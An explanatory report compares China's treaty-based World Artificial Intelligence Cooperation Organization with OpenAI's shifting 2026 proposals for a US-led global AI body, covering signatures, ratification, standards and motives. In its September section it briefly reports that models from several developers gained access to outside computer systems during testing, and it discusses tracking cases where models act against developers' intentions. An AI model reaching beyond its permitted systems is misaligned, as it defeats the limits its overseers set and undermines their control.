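# US-led and Chinese proposals for a global AI organization, 2025–2026

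## The two proposals and the terms needed to compare them

China's government and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, have each proposed a world organization on artificial intelligence. China made its proposal in July 2025 and has been recruiting states for it since. On 13 May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told reporters in Washington that the company would support a global governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. He was answering a question about President Donald Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping, due to start in Beijing a few hours later, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

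The two proposals differ in legal status. China's is now a treaty, which 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and China ratified that November. It establishes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). No government has adopted OpenAI's proposal, and a company cannot found an organization of states.

Any comparison is therefore uneven. WAICO has a text, signatories and a headquarters city, so critics can hold China to specifics. OpenAI's proposed body consists only of what its executives have described, so there are no clauses to criticize, and people can easily fill the gaps with what they hope or fear. But ministers' signatures can make a treaty look more significant than it is, and in November 2026 China was still working to get WAICO running.

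### How states create an organization

An intergovernmental organization is a body that states create by treaty, with its own legal standing, organs and staff. Legal standing lets the organization rent a building, hire people, hold money and make agreements with governments in its own name. The organs usually include an assembly of all members and a secretariat that does the daily work, often with a smaller council between them.

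On paper, WAICO fits the definition. The agreement makes it an "independent intergovernmental international organization" with its seat in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It is not a UN agency, and Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, places it outside the UN system. However, the ministry describes it as following the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

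States join a treaty in stages, which news coverage often conflates. A state that signs a treaty endorses its text but usually remains free not to join. While the state decides, however, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies most of these rules. A state that ratifies the treaty consents to take on its duties, normally after a domestic procedure such as a vote in the legislature. Some governments call this step acceptance or approval, with the same legal effect. Finally, the treaty enters into force, which means it takes legal effect for the states that have consented. This happens when the condition set in its text is met, often a minimum number of ratifications.

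China completed the first two stages almost four months apart. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted to ratify it on 6 November. Russia took the same two steps under different names. *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, reports that a government order in July covered only signature. A separate decree accepting the agreement followed in November. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Казаков, 2026) reports that the decree also instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. Governments normally send such notices to a treaty's depositary,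 which keeps its official records, so China appears to be the depositary as well as the host of the headquarters.

The Chinese foreign ministry counts a state as a founding member of WAICO once it has signed the agreement, even if it has not ratified it. On that count there were 29 founding members in mid-July and 38 by 9 November, according to the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who gave the newer figure that day. *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports his remarks, including that China was the first to ratify. China had ratified only three days earlier, so most if not all of the other 37 had at that point endorsed the text without taking on its duties.

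### What a treaty body can do that looser arrangements cannot

Governments can also cooperate on AI through a forum, a meeting place that needs no founding treaty or permanent staff. The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, has neither. Its leaders adopt declarations, and each government decides how far to act on them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts nine declarations from the G7's June 2026 summit in France, where executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined the leaders for a working lunch. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the US-led body a "forum".

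A network of agencies goes somewhat further, since its specialists can share test methods and examine the same models. But each agency depends on its own country's law and budget, and the next government can withdraw or close it.

A treaty can provide what both of these lack: dues that members are legally required to pay, staff who answer to the organization rather than to a national government, votes that bind the members who lose them, and inspectors whom members have agreed in advance to let in. Inspectors matter for verification, which means outsiders checking that a state or company keeps the rules it has accepted. Almost any arrangement allows outsiders to verify by invitation, but a right of access that holds even when it becomes embarrassing needs a firmer basis, which between states has generally meant a treaty. States decide which of these powers to write into a treaty, and many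 treaty organizations do little more than hold meetings and publish advice. WAICO's legal form allows for strong powers but is not evidence that it has any.

OpenAI's idea straddles these categories. Lehane said the body could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty organization with inspectors that sets safety standards for nuclear energy and has China among its members. But Lehane suggested that one way to build the AI version would be to connect the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with the AI safety institutes that other countries are setting up. This would create a network of agencies, which might in time grow into something like the nuclear agency, but governments would still have to negotiate a treaty.

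CAISI is the US office that evaluates advanced AI models. "AI safety institute" is the general name for a government body that tests such models and studies their risks, though some have other names, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI works by agreement with the developers. According to Tanner and colleagues, it reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 it announced arrangements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

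CAISI's position in the United States was less settled than its place at the hub of OpenAI's network suggests. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and it ruled out compulsory licensing. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency a consultative role. When Tanner and colleagues wrote in August, it was unclear whether the scheme would connect to CAISI's testing.

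### Why the United States and China matter most

CAISI and its counterparts focus most on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Before Lehane spoke, Anthropic's announcement that its frontier model Mythos posed a potential global cyber risk had shaken up AI policy in the White House, Claims Journal reported, and US officials had said before the summit that they would explore a regular channel with China on AI.

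A global AI organization could have 190 members and still fail in its purpose if the United States or China stayed out, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models. In its first report, in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN group of 40 experts, found that the United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%. These shares are a fair guide to who can train a frontier model, but they don't rank the models themselves, because a well-run laboratory can get more out of fewer chips. American developers were still ahead in late 2026, with Chinese developers their nearest rivals, and Lehane wanted Washington to use that lead to build a global mechanism.

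It is unclear how much leverage the lead provides. OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies say Chinese developers use distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, to produce rival systems at a fraction of the cost and with fewer safeguards. Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Controlling access to the best models would give an organization little power to govern AI once comparable ones were free to download.

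Most other governments have a different priority, capacity building, which means help in acquiring the skills, computing power and models needed to use and develop AI. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. In November, Guo described WAICO's focus as practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. China has thus aimed its organization at what governments said they wanted. That probably helps it recruit members, but it is little evidence of whether WAICO could restrain a dangerous model.

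### The sequence of events

China makes its main announcements on AI governance at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual trade fair and diplomatic meeting in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a regional communications body, dates the initiative to 26 July 2025. Xi then promoted it to other leaders at the summit of APEC, a grouping of Pacific Rim economies, on 1 November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The 2026 conference, held from 17 to 20 July, drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals,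 deepens global ties* (2026).

The main dates between July 2025 and early December 2026 are:

- 26 July 2025: Li Qiang proposes WAICO in Shanghai.
- 1 November 2025: Xi Jinping promotes the proposal at the APEC summit in South Korea.
- December 2025: The United States launches Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals.
- 13 May 2026: Lehane says OpenAI would support a US-led body that includes China.
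- 19 May 2026: China announces an AI dialogue with the United States, per CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- 6–7 July 2026: The UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva.
- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine states sign the WAICO agreement.
- July 2026: Altman describes OpenAI's proposed body as a "forum".
- 6 November 2026: China ratifies the WAICO agreement.
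- 18 November 2026: News outlets report Russia's acceptance of the agreement.

### Five tests for both designs

WAICO is based on a treaty, while OpenAI's proposal is only an idea, so the comparison should use questions that apply fairly to both. The first is who leads. OpenAI explicitly names the United States. China proposed WAICO and hosts it, but its foreign ministry speaks of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", so the comparison should also examine how WAICO would distribute votes, staff and money. The second question is who may join, and on what terms. Lehane spoke of countries around the world, and China says more states are welcome in WAICO, but an open invitation can still carry conditions that one of the two powers would refuse.

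The proposals can also be compared by what the body would do. Testing frontier models and spreading access to AI are both worthwhile, but they require different staff and powers, so a body designed for one may be poor at the other. A narrower comparison is who checks compliance. This covers whether any outsider could discover that a member was breaking the rules, and whether the member would then face consequences.

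The remaining test is whether Washington and Beijing would each accept the design, where the proposals' difference in status matters most. The United States can join or decline an agreement that has already been signed. China has had no formal offer of a US-led body, because the US government has not adopted OpenAI's idea, and White House officials had indicated before May 2026 that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. Beijing's likely answer therefore has to be inferred from what China has said and done about comparable arrangements.

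## How OpenAI's idea developed after May 2026

OpenAI has described its US-led body inconsistently in a press briefing, a newspaper article and a series of policy posts. Some descriptions add new powers to the body, while others drop it and keep only shared standards. China's place in the proposal also shifted. Lehane raised the possibility of Chinese participation in May, but by July was writing about a framework built on democratic values.

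### The May briefing

The opening sentence of Bloomberg's 13 May report describes a body led by the United States with China as a member, but this is the reporter's wording. In the passage that Claims Journal prints as a direct quotation, Lehane saw an opportunity to build something global and have countries "including China, potentially participate". The reporter's summary is probably fair, since the reporter also paraphrases Lehane as wanting Washington to use its lead in AI. Still, the quoted words commit OpenAI to very little, because Lehane said only "potentially", and a country can take part in a body's work without being a member.

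Other outlets then made the idea sound firmer than it was. *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), in Pakistan's Express Tribune, described it as a "formal multilateral framework". Digital Today, a South Korean outlet relying on a report in the blockchain publication Cryptopolitan, said Lehane had described the Trump–Xi meeting as a chance for the two countries to build a lasting framework for AI. Nothing in Lehane's quoted words gives China equal standing, and Bloomberg's phrase "led by the U.S." suggests a lesser role, but readers of Digital Today's version could easily take China for a co-equal founder.

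OpenAI had made the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency before. In May 2023, Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most advanced AI projects would probably eventually need something like the nuclear agency, with authority to inspect systems and require audits. Earlier that year, *Planning for AGI and beyond* had suggested that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* made a milder proposal, that frontier laboratories agree on shared safety principles, much as earlier generations had agreed on building codes and fire standards.

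### June: a federal blueprint for "democratic nations"

Three weeks after the briefing, OpenAI published a plan for American law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June. The company asked Congress to make CAISI permanent and to require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would report its findings and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also hire independent auditors every year, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raised concerns.

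OpenAI devotes only a small part of the blueprint to international cooperation. It writes that "democratic nations" should develop compatible safety frameworks and coordinate their responses to serious incidents. It also repeats Lehane's idea of linking AI safety institutes, and adds that the network could, over time, develop the methods governments need to check whether others are keeping to agreed safeguards. The proposed cooperation no longer includes China. The next recommendation is to tighten US export controls on advanced chips, which mainly target China.

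OpenAI's other June statements were less restrictive. Its *Public policy agenda*, released on 3 June, supported "international governance bodies" to coordinate on frontier risks, without limiting them to democracies. The company also wrote simply of "nations" when it called for compatible frameworks in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, a post about the Appia Foundation, which works to make safety practices compatible across companies and jurisdictions. The phrase "democratic nations" in the blueprint may therefore have been just the natural wording for a document addressed to Congress, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a considered rule of membership.

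A fourth document from that month called for a stronger international body. In this plan for the company, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, OpenAI also wanted an international body that could slow AI development. The blueprint would give CAISI much less power in the United States, where the developer would keep the final decision on every release.

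### The G7 summit and Altman's forum

Later in June, the AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian discussed common standards for advanced models with the leaders. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the seven member states, according to Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), which does not list China among the participants. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the idea of an international forum, credited to Altman, came up at these talks.

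Altman made the idea public in the Financial Times on 1 July. He proposed "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. Altman wanted the forum to act as a check on the laboratories, so that commercial pressure did not push them into unsafe racing.

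This was OpenAI's fullest description of the body so far. Unlike Lehane's version, it offered access to AI as a reward for joining and proposed including companies as well as states. Company participation would be unusual in an intergovernmental organization. Altman still cited the nuclear agency as a precedent, but he also cited global aviation safety rules and international financial standards. Governments have often developed financial standards through committees of national regulators without a treaty, so the new examples allow for a much looser arrangement than inspectors with a legal right of entry.

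Under Altman's formula, any country that participates and follows the rules gets the technology, so China could qualify as the formula is worded. Altman also argued that no single country should dominate AI, and SiliconANGLE interprets the nuclear comparison as a point about rivals, since the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the agency while they built up their arsenals. But the possibility of qualifying is weaker than an invitation, particularly if the country leading the forum writes the rules.

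### "Democratic AI" in July and August

Lehane's post of 15 July, published the day before China's signing ceremony in Shanghai, closed much of that opening. Lehane quoted Altman's forum proposal approvingly and made it part of a "US-led global AI framework" that would be based on democratic values. He also called for a "global democratic AI stack", meaning all the AI technology from chips to applications, and wrote of giving "the good guys" the tools to defend themselves against attackers.

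Lehane's post didn't mention China or formally exclude it, and the Chinese government calls its own system democratic. In American policy writing, though, "democratic AI" usually means AI from the United States and its partners, not China's, so a Chinese official reading the post would have little reason to think that Lehane had China in mind as a member. In August, OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* used similar language when it proposed that safety institutes cooperate so that "democracies and like-minded nations" could share evaluations and best practices. "Like-minded" is harder to read as including China, because diplomats use it for groups of states that already agree, and China and the United States are rarely in the same group.

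### September: slowing development and setting standards

OpenAI's emphasis changed in September, after models from several developers, including OpenAI, had gained access to outside computer systems during testing (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for compatible international approaches to measuring what models can do, keeping humans in control and deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Lehane accepted that this could slow progress in capabilities.

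The main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of ever more capable successors. Lehane wrote that the fully autonomous version was not happening yet, but that AI was already speeding up parts of the research. He argued that governments should therefore agree on ways to measure recursive self-improvement and on safety levels that developers must meet before going further.

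The post does not propose a forum or offer technology to countries that join. It also drops the phrase "democratic AI" and treats American leadership as conditional, since the United States needs credible standards at home "if it is going to lead internationally". It again does not name China. But one of Lehane's arguments is hard to reconcile with a club of democracies. Lehane expected models from around the world, including open ones, to get closer to the current frontier and become widely available. Many of those open models are Chinese, so standards that excluded China would leave much of the problem Lehane described unaddressed.

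Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for global technical standards. It proposed a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier AI complement each other, and a set of common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. A closing section is headed "The United States should lead".

Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that, under OpenAI's proposal, safety institutes around the world would help set the standards, working through CAISI. Governments and companies would use the same scale to classify incidents and the same procedures to track and report cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. An OpenAI official told Curi that the standards should cover incidents both during testing and after release.

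The proposal is narrower than Altman's forum but easier to start, because agencies can agree on what counts as a serious incident without a treaty and without settling who belongs to a new organization. It also suited that week's diplomacy. American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that reached the level of a national security risk, and any such arrangement needs a shared definition of that level. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) described the plan as a coalition, which makes it sound more like an alliance than the two proposals do. Even so, CAISI would be at the center, and *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (Gizmodo, 2026) asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to define standards for everyone.

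The next day, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, spoke directly about China. According to *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026), Baker was "cautiously optimistic" about the two countries working together on AI and called communication between them a "starting place". These remarks are friendlier than anything in the July post, but they concern contact between two governments, and Baker could hold that view whether or not China ever joined a US-led body.

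On 23 September Altman addressed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that he asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share safety incidents. Altman kept the word "democratic" but used it differently from Lehane. He argued that for AI to be democratic, laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and accountable governments had to shape them. Here he contrasted governments with companies, whereas the contrast in July had been between democracies and their adversaries.

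Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published the most recent statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. They offered a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. In September Lehane had wanted a way to decide when to slow down. The November post adds a reason to stop at some level of capability even if development is going well, which is that people should keep control of their own future. China's participation matters more for such a limit than for incident reporting, because no developer or country will want to hold back while a rival continues.

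### Why China comes and goes

Lehane named China as a possible participant in May but left it out of both later posts. The simplest explanation is that the audiences were different. In May he was answering a question about the Beijing summit, whereas the blueprint and the July post were meant to persuade American lawmakers, who favor leadership over China. By late September the US and Chinese governments were talking about AI risk, and OpenAI's executives were speaking to an international audience.

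Another possible reading, which would make the statements consistent, is that the United States and other democracies would write the standards first and China could join later by accepting them. Lehane's July post, in which Washington turns a national standard into a global approach, fits this reading, as does Altman's offer to any country that follows the rules. But Lehane didn't describe this sequence for China in either post, and accepting finished American standards would be a much smaller role than helping to write them. The May remark shows that OpenAI was willing to let China take part, but not what China would be allowed to decide.

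### From state laws to an international framework

OpenAI has a fairly clear plan for how the United States would get into a position to lead. It calls the first half of the plan "reverse federalism". States would pass closely matching laws, giving developers something near a national standard. Congress would then write that standard into federal law and override state laws on the same risks. Finally, the US government would promote the federal standard abroad as the basis for an international one.

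The state laws are the most advanced part. According to Lehane, California set the pattern by requiring developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, New York adopted a similar approach, and Illinois added independent verification of key disclosures. In September, Lehane said Massachusetts was considering its own law. That month OpenAI also endorsed four more California bills, which had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision. Two of them would set rules for the organizations that assess AI risks and audit developers.

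The federal step was much less complete. The government had only its voluntary testing scheme, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated a draft bill. Congress had still not passed the mandatory law OpenAI wanted when Lehane wrote in September, and he urged it to act before adjourning. Internationally, there had been the conversations at Évian, and safety institutes were already cooperating to some extent. No government had taken up the forum, and on 22 September Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

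In July, Lehane had called national legislation "critical" for the international framework, but by September OpenAI was no longer willing to wait for it. Lehane proposed that laboratories begin setting standards among themselves, "with or without government support", and the call for global technical standards followed before Congress had acted. Urgency may justify this, but moving ahead of Congress weakens the US claim to lead, because other governments can reasonably ask why they should adopt American standards that Congress has not yet imposed on American companies.

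The route would also settle much of the international standard's content before foreign governments join. Lehane's core elements are published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, all taken from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. They would pass through Congress before becoming part of the standard. Allies with similar rules might not mind, but China would be joining a system that began in American state legislatures.

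### The self-interest objection

OpenAI had good reason to draft regulations itself if it expected to be regulated. The Institute for Security and Technology's annotated critique of the June blueprint, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), draws attention to the timing. OpenAI offered Washington a complete framework when Washington was looking for one, in the same week that Altman was meeting congressional leaders. OpenAI was also preparing to go public. The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI’s “third phase” and IPO-day priorities* connects the share sale to the June blueprint, noting that investors in public markets tend to press for clarity about how a company governs its risks.

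OpenAI also had a more immediate commercial motive. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, and OpenAI had agreed to release its coming GPT-5.6 models first to partners the government approved, SiliconANGLE reports. A developer in that position would have good reason to want settled procedures, and in July Lehane asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach" to testing.

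Some of the blueprint's details fit a skeptical view of OpenAI's motives. CAISI could not stop a release, its delays would not hold up a developer, and federal law would override stricter state rules on the same risks. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, which would probably exclude Chinese rivals more often than American ones. Altman's international forum would reward countries with access to technology that OpenAI sells.

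OpenAI responds that its proposals would give companies less power than they have under the present arrangement. Lehane argued that frontier laboratories now largely write their own rules, and that public standards with independent verification would take that power away from them. The requirements would apply to a few rich laboratories and not to startups. Lehane also warned against using safety rules to restrict open-weight models or protect established companies. The OpenAI blueprint would leave the pace of AI development to democratic governments rather than to any one company.

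This is a good answer to the fear that OpenAI wants to burden small competitors with paperwork. It is less convincing about competition among the leading companies, because a company that helps write a test can design it around its own strengths. Wider access to AI also doesn't necessarily distribute power more widely. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman promises people access to powerful AI but not a range of competing providers, so OpenAI could remain at the center while presenting itself as a force for decentralization.

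OpenAI's conduct gives mixed evidence of its commitment. The company accepted annual audits and incident reports that will cost it money, and in September it endorsed several California bills, including some it had earlier declined to support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (2026) that the blueprint far exceeded expectations, but warned that implementation would matter a great deal. But ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week after their leaders called for pacing frontier AI development. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

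OpenAI wanted an international body that could slow development everywhere, but a national evaluator that could only give advice. Self-interest would explain this, because slowing all developers would hurt OpenAI less than slowing only American ones. A sincere concern about safety would also explain it, because slowing only American developers might let others take the lead. Since either motive would lead to the same design, studying OpenAI's motives won't settle whether the design is good. In July, analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, offered a more useful test. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, they argued that the G7 should accept the industry's help in setting standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable.

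## How China's proposal became a treaty organization

China's proposal went from a speech to a ratified treaty in a little over 15 months, while OpenAI was still changing its description of a US-led body. The ideas behind the proposal go back to 2023. The dates are clear because Chinese officials publicized the ceremonies, but they have said much less about the treaty's terms, so members' obligations are mostly unclear.

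### From principles to a proposal

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing summit on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. The initiative is a short statement of Chinese positions, with nothing for other governments to sign. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system, and it opposes "exclusive groups" that would stop others from doing so. It also supports discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI. WAICO is roughly such an institution, but China set it up outside the UN.

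In 2024 China added the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The plan aimed to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). It focused on what developing countries would get, whereas the 2023 initiative had largely been about who should have a say in the rules. WAICO has kept the 2024 plan's emphasis.

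Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, in his opening speech at that year's Shanghai conference. China Daily reports that he mentioned deepfakes, the proliferation of AI, and hallucinations, in which AI models present invented facts as true. He said that global governance of AI appeared fragmented and that governments needed a framework of rules with broad consensus behind it. A new organization may not reduce fragmentation, since it adds another forum for governments to attend. Li's argument works only if WAICO attracts enough states to pull existing efforts together, or at least coordinates closely with them.

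The conference also adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan that day, three days after the Trump administration had published its similarly named AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan has 13 points, on subjects including computing infrastructure, data, energy use and technical standards. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and arrangements to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. It also supports the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

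The Action Plan is not binding. China Daily reports that more than 1,000 representatives from over 40 countries and international organizations attended the opening ceremony, but their attendance did not commit their governments to the plan. The plan is also separate from WAICO, so a government can support either without the other. Its safety measures are more specific than anything in the official summaries of the WAICO agreement, so attributing them to WAICO would overstate the safety program China has announced for the organization.

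### APEC and the preparations of 2026

Xi presented the proposal at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. According to Fudan University, it was the first time he had formally done so at a multilateral summit. He hoped the organization would provide the world with "public goods" on AI through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards.

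APEC's leaders did not endorse the organization. This was a limited setback, because APEC works by consensus and includes the United States, so governments that favored the idea could not have secured an endorsement on their own. China had more success with individual states. By the end of July 2026, at least five of APEC's 21 members had signed the agreement: China itself, Russia, Indonesia, Brunei and Vietnam.

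On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office, held a briefing on a new white paper about global governance. Officials said that China was accelerating the establishment of WAICO. CGTN reported that Shanghai was still the tentative choice for the headquarters. Governments met there a month later to sign the treaty. The organization was to be a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation and practical projects.

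China had also been building support at the UN. Caixin Global reports that the initiative accelerated after China and Zambia promoted AI capacity building at UN headquarters in New York. A partner such as Zambia helps Beijing present WAICO as something developing countries asked for. But none of these accounts describes a negotiating conference or a draft from another government. Other states may have shaped the text in private, as often happens before a signing, so the public record is weak evidence of how much of it China wrote.

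### The signing in Shanghai

Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. Among the other governments, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the presidential office, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

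Xi presented the organization the next day at the conference, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres also spoke. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called it a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development". He also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, among other help that Caixin Global lists. China made these promises on its own behalf and could keep them with or without WAICO.

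Guterres welcomed the new body as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reports, and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". China could reasonably take this as support. The remark is also awkward for OpenAI's proposal, in which one country would lead and companies would take part. But Guterres added that every nation needed a seat at the table, and the new body has only 29 signatories, compared with the UN's 193 members.

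Guterres also used the occasion to promote the UN's own work. According to Caixin Global, he said that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity building, and that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. Both overlap with what China wants WAICO to do. He went further on safety than WAICO's sponsors had, asking for mutually recognized standards on model testing, risk identification and liability, three topics that the Chinese summaries of the WAICO agreement don't mention.

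Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was the most enthusiastic of the visiting leaders that Xinhua and Caixin Global quote. He thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Before its headquarters was running, he offered to host a regional office for Central Asia.

Many other governments attended the Shanghai conference without signing. The Shanghai government counted 102 countries and organizations there, more than three times the number of signatories, though the organizations may not have been able to sign. Events over the next two weeks suggested that some governments may also have needed more time for approval at home.

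### From 29 founding members to 38

China continued to collect signatures after the ceremony. Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July. The next day Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a meeting with Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, and Georgia and Tanzania signed as well, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats from the Beijing embassies signed for the other six countries. This makes no legal difference as long as the diplomats had authority to sign.

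These eight bring the total to 37, one short of the 38 founding members that the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced on 9 November. Either the original 29 did not include China, or another state signed on a different date.

The ministry's account of the July ceremony doesn't make clear whether the 29 countries include China, since it reports Wang Yi's signature first and then mentions "representatives of 29 countries". Other reports suggest more clearly that they do. Xinhua wrote that 29 countries had signed, with Wang Yi signing for China, and then named some of "the other countries". Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, wrote in November that Russia, China and 27 other countries had signed on 16 July. The regional breakdown in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* is also consistent with a total that includes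 China. It names six countries and adds 10 African and 12 Asian ones, which makes 28, so China would be the twenty-ninth if it isn't already among the 12 Asian countries.

So China was probably one of the original 29, and the missing state probably signed with less publicity. Guo did not name it. The two announced rounds of signatures add up to 37, but the gap is small and there is no reason to suspect the ministry of inflating its figure.

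### What the founding agreement contains

Official accounts summarize the agreement but do not reproduce its articles. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair" for all humanity. Its principles include the UN Charter, shared benefits and a people-centered approach.

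Summaries from Russia and its neighbors describe the purpose slightly differently. RCC lists wider access to AI technologies and services as a separate objective, alongside safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, and Sputnik gives much the same list. The two versions are compatible, but access is a more concrete promise than fairness, so a member could more easily complain if it wasn't delivered.

The state broadcaster CCTV gave the fullest Chinese summary of the agreement on 19 July, in a report that Yicai carried. CCTV said the agreement also covers the organization's functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership, but gave no details of any of them. It did not report how WAICO works: which organs it has, whether members vote or decide by consensus, who pays, how a state joins later, and how many ratifications bring the treaty into force. CCTV's list doesn't mention a budget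 or entry into force, though it was not meant to be complete.

CCTV described the organization China had in mind as a platform for exchange and cooperation whose members remain free to work with third parties. It said membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints or limits on a country's AI development. That wording could allow constraints that members consider necessary. But CCTV was reassuring governments that might worry about joining, so it most likely means that WAICO will require little of them.

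The way Russia accepted the WAICO agreement gives some indirect evidence about the organization's powers. Under Russia's 1995 law on international treaties, parliament must ratify an agreement to join an international organization if that body's decisions would legally bind Russia or if it would take over some of the state's powers. Kazakov reported in November that the Russian government had instead accepted the agreement by decree. Russian officials therefore probably read the text as giving WAICO no power to bind its members. They could be wrong, but their reading agrees with CCTV's description.

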